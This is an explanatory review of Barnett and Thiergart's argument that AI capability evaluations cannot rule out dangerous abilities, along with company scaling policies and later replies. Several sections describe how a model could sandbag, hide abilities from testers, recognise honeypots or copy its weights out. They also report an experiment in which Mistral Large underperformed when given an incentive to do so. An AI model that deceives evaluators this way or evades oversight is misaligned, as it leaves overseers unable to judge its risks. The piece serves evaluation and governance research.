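# Barnett and Thiergart on what AI evaluations for catastrophic risk can and cannot show, and the replies

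## What evaluations were expected to do, 2023 to November 2024

AI evaluations are tests that developers, governments and independent groups run on an AI system to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have used them to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release or develop further. The gravest worry is that a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that these tests can establish that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and that governments should therefore not base policy mainly on them.

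Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart were then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, whose Technical Governance Team does technical research to support AI policy. Thiergart founded the team in February 2024, and MIRI now lists her as its former research lead. Barnett, a physicist by training, joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and now studies the uses and limits of evaluations.

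### Capabilities, propensities and two sources of harm

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. Measuring its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice, requires a different kind of test. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based a plan for AI governance on this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Their group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the plan is a good guide to what people inside the companies hoped evaluations would do.

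Shevlane and colleagues considered extreme harm from misuse, where people use an AI system to cause harm, and from misalignment, where the system itself acts against its developers' intentions and causes harm. Skill at breaking into computer networks matters for both, since a criminal could exploit it and so could a misaligned system that was evading oversight. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. The rule is attractive because the developer of a model that lacks those abilities can leave aside how it would choose to act, and the group expected tests of this propensity to be the most difficult to build.

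Under the plan, developers would test smaller models before a large training run and try to forecast what the larger model could do. They would test again at intervals during training, before release, and after release. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying or pausing a run.

Testers seldom have a model carry out the dangerous act itself, such as attacking a real power station, because that could cause real harm. Instead they use a proxy task, a safer or simpler substitute. The model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort to get its best performance through prompting, further training or added tools. One common method is a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

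Elicitation matters because abilities can go unnoticed for a long time. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance significantly. A success on a test therefore sets a lower bound on what the system can do. A null result, in which the dangerous ability does not appear, is harder to interpret, because it is reassuring only if it supports an upper bound, a level of capability that the system does not exceed.

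### Thresholds and safeguards in the first company policies

Three companies turned this thinking into written policy within eight months. Anthropic (2023) went first, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50% success rate across a set list of tasks.

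Each level is a capability threshold, a level of capability set in advance that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. At level 3, Anthropic would need security that made criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before release, experts would also have to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. If the company's ability to train models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause. A second version of the policy followed in October 2024, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced it.

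Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could deploy a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below. For models whose abilities reached the critical grade, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions. Capability tests cannot provide that evidence because it concerns the model's propensities.

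Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Each was the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular path. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. If a model's test results triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. The first version left misaligned AI to future work, and even its "autonomy" threshold concerned people misusing autonomous models.

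A model could cross a dangerous threshold undetected between tests, so Anthropic and Google planned to set a warning threshold below it. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Both companies measured it in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Its buffer was a factor of six, so a model that just missed the warning threshold at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous one at the next, after a fourfold increase. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase with a sixfold buffer, which left no margin for error in the estimate. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled and to forecast coming risks. It did not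 state a buffer, but Barnett and Thiergart consider its plan to depend on one implicitly.

The companies described in some detail what they would do if a test indicated danger. If no test did, they would carry on, a decision that would rest on null results.

### From a null result to a safety case

A safety case is an explicit, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long written them. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out what a safety case about hacking would look like. They used an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot cause the harm even without safeguards. Developers could instead argue that safeguards would stop a capable model, or that a capable model would reliably behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose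 inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and because developers were already relying on it, whether or not they said so.

The main claim in their template is that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

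The next step is proxy tasks, which here are capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into a practice computer and retrieves a string of text. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well people at different skill levels do with only an internet search. If the AI does not raise the non-expert to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that this risk model is not a concern.

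Goemans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their own template. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the model does badly. A hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws and train the model on it more effectively than any evaluator could. The model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, though they thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Some claims in the template have no supporting evidence, including the claim that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. They write that the template does not guarantee safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems.

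### The two procedures and their hidden inferences

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, a companion paper that preceded their better-known one, reduced this practice to two procedures. For a model that already exists, there are four steps:

1. Evaluators identify threat vectors, the routes by which the system could cause a catastrophe.
2. They design proxy tasks for each route.
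3. They test the system on those tasks, with whatever elicitation they can manage.
4. If the system fails, they conclude that it cannot cause a catastrophe by those routes.

Evaluators make an unstated inference between the third step and the fourth. They have seen one system fail certain tasks under certain prompts and tools, and they conclude that nobody could get the harmful result from it and that it could not produce that result unaided.

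Forecasting takes five steps, because the system in question does not exist yet:

1. Evaluators identify the routes by which a more capable future system could cause a catastrophe.
2. They look for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.
3. They design proxy tasks for the precursors.
4. They test the present system on those tasks.
5. If it fails, they conclude that the developer can go on scaling up by a set amount before the next test.

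This second procedure requires everything the first does, since missing a precursor is as misleading as missing a danger. It also assumes that the precursor will appear before the danger, early enough for someone to act on it.

### "Declare and Justify"

Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to state such inferences as assumptions and defend them. They named three for existing models: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat vector, failure on the proxy tasks implies failure at the dangerous task, and elicitation has been good enough to bring out what the system can do. If any one of these is false, the conclusion is unsupported. For example, even flawless elicitation on a hacking exercise doesn't show that a model is safe if the danger is in biology and nobody tested for it.

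Three of the seven assumptions about future models extend the same demands to them: coverage of future threat vectors, valid proxy tasks for the precursors, and adequate elicitation of the precursors. The other four are specific to forecasting. The two that matter most are that no system can acquire the dangerous ability without first showing the precursor, and that the gap between the two is large enough. For example, under Anthropic's interval of one test per fourfold increase in effective compute, if the true gap were only threefold, a model could fail to trigger the alarm at one test and be past the danger point by the next. The remaining two assumptions are that developers track everything that contributes to capability, including computing power, better algorithms and scaffolds, and that their forecasts from those inputs are accurate.

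Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, but not for misalignment. For misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at eliciting a model's abilities. They can have an advantage because they can use versions of the model without safety training and train it specifically for the dangerous task, though they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. For misalignment, evaluators need to do better than the model itself, which might use its abilities better than any human tester can elicit them and might have reason to hide them.

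In their abstract, Barnett and Thiergart make their strongest proposal, that regulation based on evaluations should require a halt to AI development if the tests demonstrate unacceptable danger or if developers have not adequately justified the assumptions behind the tests. In the body of the paper, they say only that regulation could mandate this. The company policies allow a developer to continue if its model fails every test for dangerous capabilities. Under either version of the proposal, the developer would also have to show why failing the tests means that the model lacks those capabilities.

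Barnett and Thiergart also held that developers could not then justify many of the assumptions well. A regulator who applied the rule strictly in 2024 would therefore have had to stop frontier development wherever misalignment was one of the risks to be ruled out. The rule's effect depends largely on how good a justification must be to count as adequate, and under a lenient regulator it could become a formality.

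### Limits that evaluators had already conceded

The people who ran the tests already knew of most of these doubts. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threats, unnoticed abilities and deceptive behaviour among the limitations of evaluation, and warned against trusting the results too much. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models", and took this as a reason to use close to its best elicitation in every test.

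In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), staff at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. They had "a long way to go" before they could claim to elicit performance close to the best a well-motivated user might get. They had also found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one was a poor guide to how much a model could help in the others. They still thought the tests well worth running to check companies' claims, improve safeguards and warn governments.

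METR, an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, on autonomy and AI research tasks. The models did no better than the best public model METR had already examined, but METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities.

The evaluators mostly treated such limits as unfinished work, and asked for better elicitation, fuller access to models and more time. In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued instead that, however thorough the testing, evaluations that judge a system by its observed behaviour cannot set upper bounds on its capabilities, reliably forecast future capabilities, robustly assess misalignment or cover threats that nobody has thought of.

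## The argument of November 2024 and its consequences for policy

Barnett and Thiergart began their second paper with what evaluations can do. If a system finds a class of security flaws, or manipulates people in a controlled study, then it has that ability, and the testers have a lower bound on its capabilities. The developer then knows the minimum its security must withstand, but not how much more it may have to.

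Even a lower bound holds only for the kind of task the testers used. If a system correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but not necessarily on the problems a criminal needs to solve. Barnett and Thiergart worried mainly that a system would do better in the real world, where it might find approaches that nobody had tested. It could also do worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, warns that models can reach correct multiple-choice answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

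### When tests can rule out misuse

Evaluations could also, in principle, show whether people can misuse an existing model. For this, as in the companion paper, testers must be better than attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. That requires giving testers better access to the model and keeping its weights from being published or stolen. If such testers still cannot use the model to cause harm, attackers should fail too. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A safety case of this kind therefore depends as much on the company's computer security as on its test results.

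It also depends on who the attacker is. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but a state may have equal expertise and more money, and outsiders cannot judge how capable it is because the information is classified. This matters less while a model is no better than human experts, since a state could more easily do the work itself, but more once the model offers something new or can automate an attack on a large scale. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet the condition and very probably missed important threats or failed to bring out what models could do.

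### No upper bound

Their main evidence for the first limit came from hacking. CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests Meta released in 2024, includes programs with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Barnett and Thiergart reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws in the original test. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on one attempt and 100% when allowed several.

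Google's own account confirms the jump, but the percentages are average scores that include partial credit. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of the company's security research team Project Zero, reported averages of 0.05, 0.71 and 1.00. When they repeated the original test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty, all from partial solutions.

The original test gave the model a whole source file and required an answer with no reasoning. Naptime let it reason at length, browse the code, run Python and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised the score of Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to 0.72 over twenty attempts.

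Buffer overflows also showed the largest improvement. On a second group of tests, after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32 with one attempt, and from 0.32 to 0.55 with twenty. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on either group, apparently because it could not use the tools reliably.

Developers have long since replaced these models, but testers still find large gains. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens, or fragments of text, an AI agent could process during a hacking task. It estimated that leading models limited to 2.5 million tokens would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they would do so on tasks that take about 14 hours. Attackers could afford the larger budget. In the tests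 behind AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

Extra computing does not always raise scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they ran on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. They attributed this to their own test procedure and did not rule out larger gains with other tools or scaffolds. Scores that stop rising with one kind of extra effort may still rise with another.

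Barnett and Thiergart saw another difficulty in a model's ability to learn from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might appear safe, then learn the missing skills while working on the task.

### Which parts are logic and which are evidence

As a matter of logic, failing to find an ability does not prove its absence, and few evaluators would dispute this. Mahran (2026) calls the point a commonplace and proves a more exact version in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, one of the few works to cite Barnett and Thiergart by name for it.

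Mahran describes the tester and the model by which inputs each can tell apart. If the model can draw every distinction the tester can, and has accurate information about how the tester perceives things, it can answer exactly as a weaker system would, and the tester will see no difference. A model that confuses two inputs the tester can separate must give both the same answer, and a tester who tries both will notice. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model distinguishes, but not a maximum unless the model cooperates. The proof shows that such a disguise can exist, but not whether a particular model could work it out or how likely it is to try.

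Barnett and Thiergart also made the stronger claim that a null result is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. Logic does not settle this, because a search that falls short of proof can still be good evidence, depending on how often it succeeds when there is something to find. The Naptime result shows that a test run without tools and reasoning missed a great deal, but not that a thorough test would miss as much.

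Their third claim was that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has been as good as it could be. This is a claim about current research, and it could change. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers conceded much the same point: there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop trying. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether there is a point beyond which a larger computing budget no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. If this works, testers will have a stopping rule for computing power, but not for further training or for tools that nobody has built yet.

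### Three ways a forecast can turn out

The company policies used tests of present models to decide how far a developer could safely scale up. Barnett and Thiergart described three possible outcomes:

- The precursor capability appears well before the dangerous one, and the developer has time to put safeguards in place. The policies assume this outcome.
- The precursor appears first, but the gap is shorter than expected. The model becomes dangerous before the next scheduled test.
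- The two appear together, perhaps because some third factor produces both, and nobody gets a warning.

More frequent testing would help if the gap between success on the precursor and success on the dangerous task were short, but it could not provide a warning if there were no gap. A sudden jump also does not require a larger model, because a better scaffold could improve performance on both tasks at the same time with no change in training compute.

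Barnett and Thiergart called the assumptions behind such forecasts unjustifiable. They argued that nobody can guarantee that precursors will appear before dangerous abilities, but gave no example of a dangerous ability that arrived without its precursor. Their argument is enough if developers carry the burden of proof, but much less persuasive if critics do. Barnett and Scher (2025) were more cautious in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they wrote that it was unclear whether precursors would always come first and listed the question among those that needed research.

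If a forecast fails, a developer worried about misuse can still test the finished model and decline to release it, provided nobody steals it. Testing a misaligned model after training may be too late, because the model could cause harm during training or while the company's own staff are using it, for example by defeating internal security and copying its weights to an outside server.

### Systems that might hide what they can do

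A misaligned system might make better use of its abilities than testers can, or it might sandbag. Some researchers had proposed countering sandbagging by training the model on the dangerous task until it showed what it could do. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that this might work where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws. They did not think it could reveal superhuman abilities, because nobody can write examples of a type of flaw that no human has discovered.

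This objection is weaker where a computer can check success automatically, as it could in the Naptime tests. Testers could then reward any attack that works, without needing an example for the model to copy. But they still could not reward an attack that the model never tries during training.

Full knowledge of a system's abilities would not show how it would use them, and Barnett and Thiergart wrote that the field lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring such propensities. They discussed the honeypot, a staged situation in which a system appears able to do harm unobserved. Doing harm there is evidence of misalignment, but a system that declines may either be well behaved or have recognised the test, a problem that evaluators have since met in practice.

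The statement about theory is now too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for human tests, to measure propensities. It measures a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Among systems of similar ability, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in performance. But a model has no obvious reason to conceal any of these traits. Barnett and Thiergart were concerned with a system that behaves well because it expects scrutiny, and such a system could also distort a measurement based on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current assessments unreliable for both capabilities and propensities.

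### Threats that nobody has thought of

Testers can look only for dangers that someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart gave the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that human experts had missed. They expected the problem to grow. A system that can teach itself new skills has no fixed set of abilities to test, and if AI takes over AI research, capabilities may advance faster than human evaluators can follow.

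Safety engineers in every field face hazards nobody has imagined. Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore needs the claim that AI makes such hazards unusually likely. They supported this claim by pointing out how differently models and humans learn, which is a reason for concern but gives no estimate of how often testers will miss something serious.

### From the limits to policy

Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations can mark the latest point at which someone must act. The right time may have been earlier, because the model may have had the dangerous ability before anyone managed to elicit it in a test. Under a policy of waiting for a positive result, precautions could therefore come too late or never, so evaluations cannot be the only trigger for them.

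They went further and wrote that evaluations should not be the main determinant of policy either. This does not follow from the limits alone. An unreliable instrument can still be the best one available, so the conclusion requires a comparison with whatever would take its place. Barnett and Thiergart did not make that comparison. On the question of what to do instead, they wrote, "we do not have an adequate answer", because nobody understands AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety. They offered five preliminary recommendations:

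- Independent auditors should have the same access as developers, including untreated versions of the model, fine-tuning and the best scaffolds. They could test first, let the developer test, then review its work and follow up.
- Developers should commit to halting development if a model crosses a red line, at least until they can make a principled case for safety. The lines should be much more conservative than reliable tests would require, and trusted outsiders should be able to verify compliance.
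- Companies should build several layers of cybersecurity against outside attackers, dishonest staff and AI systems that try to copy themselves out.
- They should monitor systems continuously for signs of misalignment.
- Funders should support research that could replace the present reliance on capability tests.

The first two recommendations still depend on evaluations, which is consistent with the view that evaluations are useful but insufficient. The red lines are the most demanding, and the paper leaves open how conservative they should be. Barnett and Thiergart also foresaw how companies might avoid the red lines. After a positive result, a company would have strong commercial reasons to accept a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science was too immature to justify a halt. It could use the doubts they raised about null results as an excuse to ignore the positive result.

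### What the team has proposed since

Since 2025, the team has argued that governments should prepare to stop AI development by international agreement. In their May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Private companies could continue with little regulation, the United States could run a national project to win the race, or rival states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher preferred the fourth, in which countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments could use it to impose a Halt, a moratorium that might last for decades. Barnett and Scher conceded that a Halt lacked political support, and asked governments first to preserve the option of imposing one.

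The MIRI Technical Governance Team still supports government testing. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the team's blog, a member welcomed a US bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information for evaluation before deploying advanced systems. The writer's main domestic criticism was that the bill did not require disclosure before training or internal use. The 2024 paper had warned that a misaligned system could already be dangerous at those stages.

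Eleven days later the team released a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it could be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Members would locate existing AI chips, keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues published the proposal in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

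The link to the 2024 argument is clearest where they answer the suggestion that the world could wait and pause later, replying that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear and that the world must stop before someone trains a dangerous system. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cited the 2024 paper on the difficulty of evaluating models in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, where it wrote that it would ideally limit capabilities directly. But developers can learn a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas they can estimate the computing power for training in advance, and inspectors can check that amount.

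Doubts about evaluations are not enough to justify a worldwide halt. The case for the treaty also depends on two beliefs, that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time and that failure could cause human extinction. Someone who rejects either belief could accept everything in the 2024 paper and still oppose the treaty.

A limit on computing power also has a version of the problem it is meant to avoid, because it assumes that nobody can build a superintelligence below the limit. The MIRI Technical Governance Team called this a gamble. It cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if the treaty took two years to come into force, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what had previously required 9 × 10^24. The larger figure is more than twice the team's estimate of the computing power used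 to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in early 2025. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to slow this decline, and the team set the limit below the 2025 frontier to leave some margin.

A cap on training also does not prevent gains from computing power used after training. The gains that AISI measured came from letting finished models work for longer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published a fellowship project in August 2026 on what this trend means for training thresholds.

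## Researchers' replies from 2025 on what a null result shows

Few researchers have answered Barnett and Thiergart by name. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, did so in March 2025 in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They mainly wanted companies to publish results for each model both with and without its safeguards. One objection they considered was that an unknown prompt or scaffold might bring out abilities the tests had missed. They called this a valid concern and said policymakers should treat test results as lower bounds and keep "conservative safety margins" when making decisions.

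### How large a margin would have to be

Bowen and colleagues did not say how large the margins should be, though the size could change the conclusion of their own case study. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions designed to indicate dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. If 60% were the highest acceptable score, they wrote, Claude and Gemini might be safe even with their weights published. But Claude would no longer qualify if the margin were more than 5 points, nor would Gemini if it were more than 15. They offered the numbers as an illustration, not as a finding about these models.

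Past shortfalls vary too much to set a single margin. In Google's Naptime experiment, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's average score by 66 points on one group of hacking tasks and by 6 points on another. If the limit were 60%, a 66-point margin would fail every model, even one that answered nothing correctly. A 6-point margin would have covered only a small part of the 66-point gain. Barnett and Thiergart had pointed out the same difficulty in deciding how strong security measures should be.

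In an online discussion, *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant agreed that tests could not give strict guarantees against future elicitation techniques. The participant argued that evaluators could still estimate a range of likely capabilities, and that a developer could act when the 95% upper bound of that range crossed a threshold. To estimate such a range, evaluators would need records of how much later methods had added to earlier scores, for many models and many kinds of task, and they have some of these records for hacking. Even good records would be a poor guide to a model that was hiding its abilities. Bowen and colleagues left misalignment out of their proposal for a related reason, accepting that capability tests may reveal little about a deceptive model.

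### A red team in place of the attacker

Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be misaligned, makes a more detailed case for upper bounds in its blog post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* The post defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, meaning a score on some measure of risk that a particular model will not exceed in a particular setting. Redwood Research considers whether a given procedure achieves this to be a messy empirical question.

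The post separates two tasks that evaluators often treat as one. The first is to establish the most that human attackers could get out of a model by prompting it, retraining it or adding tools. The second is to establish the worst the model might do by itself if something it encounters in use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. In both cases the developer uses a substitute at least as dangerous as the real threat and measures how much harm it can do.

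A red team, a group of people who try to misuse the model on the developer's behalf, can substitute for human attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who would try and are probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too. Barnett and Thiergart had accepted this reasoning in principle but doubted that it would hold for hostile states, which the example doesn't cover.

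Attackers also improve, because researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research proposes treating each result as valid only for current conditions and repeating the tests as methods advance. The red team can read the same publications as the terrorists, so it should keep its lead. If a new method makes the model dangerous, the developer can restrict access.

This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can repeat the test but cannot act on the result. A single test before release would have to anticipate everything outsiders might later invent, and Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot find a substitute for the whole machine learning research community. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore stands for such models. Even a secure model poses some risk between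 the publication of a new method and the next test.

### When the model itself may hold back

It is harder to set an upper limit on what a model might do by itself, because the model may underperform when tested. Redwood Research was concerned about sandbagging, but also about more mundane causes, such as a leftover aversion to harmful tasks or a tendency to imitate how a person would do the work when the model has a better method.

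Developers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task, or on tasks like it. This removes the underperformance only if the model also holds back on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. The first condition can fail because a developer may have only a few dangerous tasks to train on, and a model could hold back on just the one kept for the final test. The second can fail because human graders may not recognise the model's best possible performance, and so cannot reward it.

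Researchers can check such methods by building a model to hide a known ability and seeing whether testers can recover it. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, found that prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability on a programming task. They recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires. These results are good evidence against relying on prompts alone. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning would work on a model that had learned to hide an ability without anyone intending it, because the researchers designed the concealment themselves.

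Redwood Research also acknowledges that an experiment of this kind can show only that a method recovers performance somebody has already observed. If a model has an ability that no one has managed to bring out, testers have no known level to compare the result with. This is close to Barnett and Thiergart's claim that testers have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

The post's reassurance about the models of its time rested instead on its author's view that they were not capable of selective sandbagging. Mahran reviews an experiment that makes this less reassuring. The model Mistral Large was told to do its best on a set of mathematics questions, but it scored lower when it came across a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform. The experimenters did not establish its motive.

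### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier developers had often reported how reliably their open models refused dangerous requests, but such results are little evidence of what happens after an attacker removes the refusals.

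Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version to perform as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser, and another to perform as well as possible on hacking exercises.

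They compared the results with those of o3, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The biology training raised scores substantially. On one test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The first score was therefore a very poor measure of capability. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. The two performed similarly on average on another set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

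The extra training made little difference in hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

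The study is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, but it does not test the worst case. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they might have fallen short of the model's maximum because their training data were limited and their tools simple. An attacker could also restore some of the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The researchers also estimated that with 367 tries per exercise, the model would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker working privately on copied software might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

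The conclusion that gpt-oss is below "High" also depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 is below "High", because the comparison shows only that gpt-oss is roughly at or below o3's level. OpenAI's judgement about o3 itself relied partly on capability tests. The claim that gpt-oss adds little to what other open models offer is easier to defend, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models and so probably underestimated them, which would make gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. But as they point out, a series of releases that each add only a little could still reach a dangerous level.

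### Why passing a test may not prove danger

Several months before Barnett and Thiergart's paper, Luca Righetti described an asymmetry that seems to be the reverse of theirs. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in August 2024, he wrote that if an AI fails the existing tests, "it's probably safe", but if it succeeds, it is still unclear whether it is dangerous.

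Righetti illustrated this with a company that wants to know whether its model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon. The model answers difficult biology questions as well as doctoral students do, but laboratory work requires more than knowledge. A later model might also diagnose why an expert's experiment failed, but an amateur might not know what to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to follow its advice. Even if the model helps amateurs in a real laboratory, sceptics can object that the task was easier than making a weapon, or that terrorists would not have such good facilities. Each success leads to a harder test, and the company never reaches a result that everyone accepts as grounds for costly precautions.

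The two asymmetries are compatible because they concern different inferences. Barnett and Thiergart ask what a score shows about a model's ability. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too. Righetti asks what ability on an easy task shows about ability on a much harder one. If the easy task is a necessary part of the hard one, a model that truly cannot do the easy task cannot do the hard one either. Wallace and colleagues reasoned the same way about hacking. Poor results strongly suggested that a model lacked key skills, but good results did not establish that it had reached the "High" threshold.

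Righetti's reassurance therefore holds only if a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. In one of the biology studies he cited, the human experts could use tools and the models could not, and he noted that a model with web search or further training might do much better. The reassurance also fails if the model can reach the harmful result without doing the task it failed. And it is temporary, because models eventually pass the easy tests. Righetti warned that this could happen as early as 2025 or 2026, and Anthropic later found that its biology tests gave ambiguous results.

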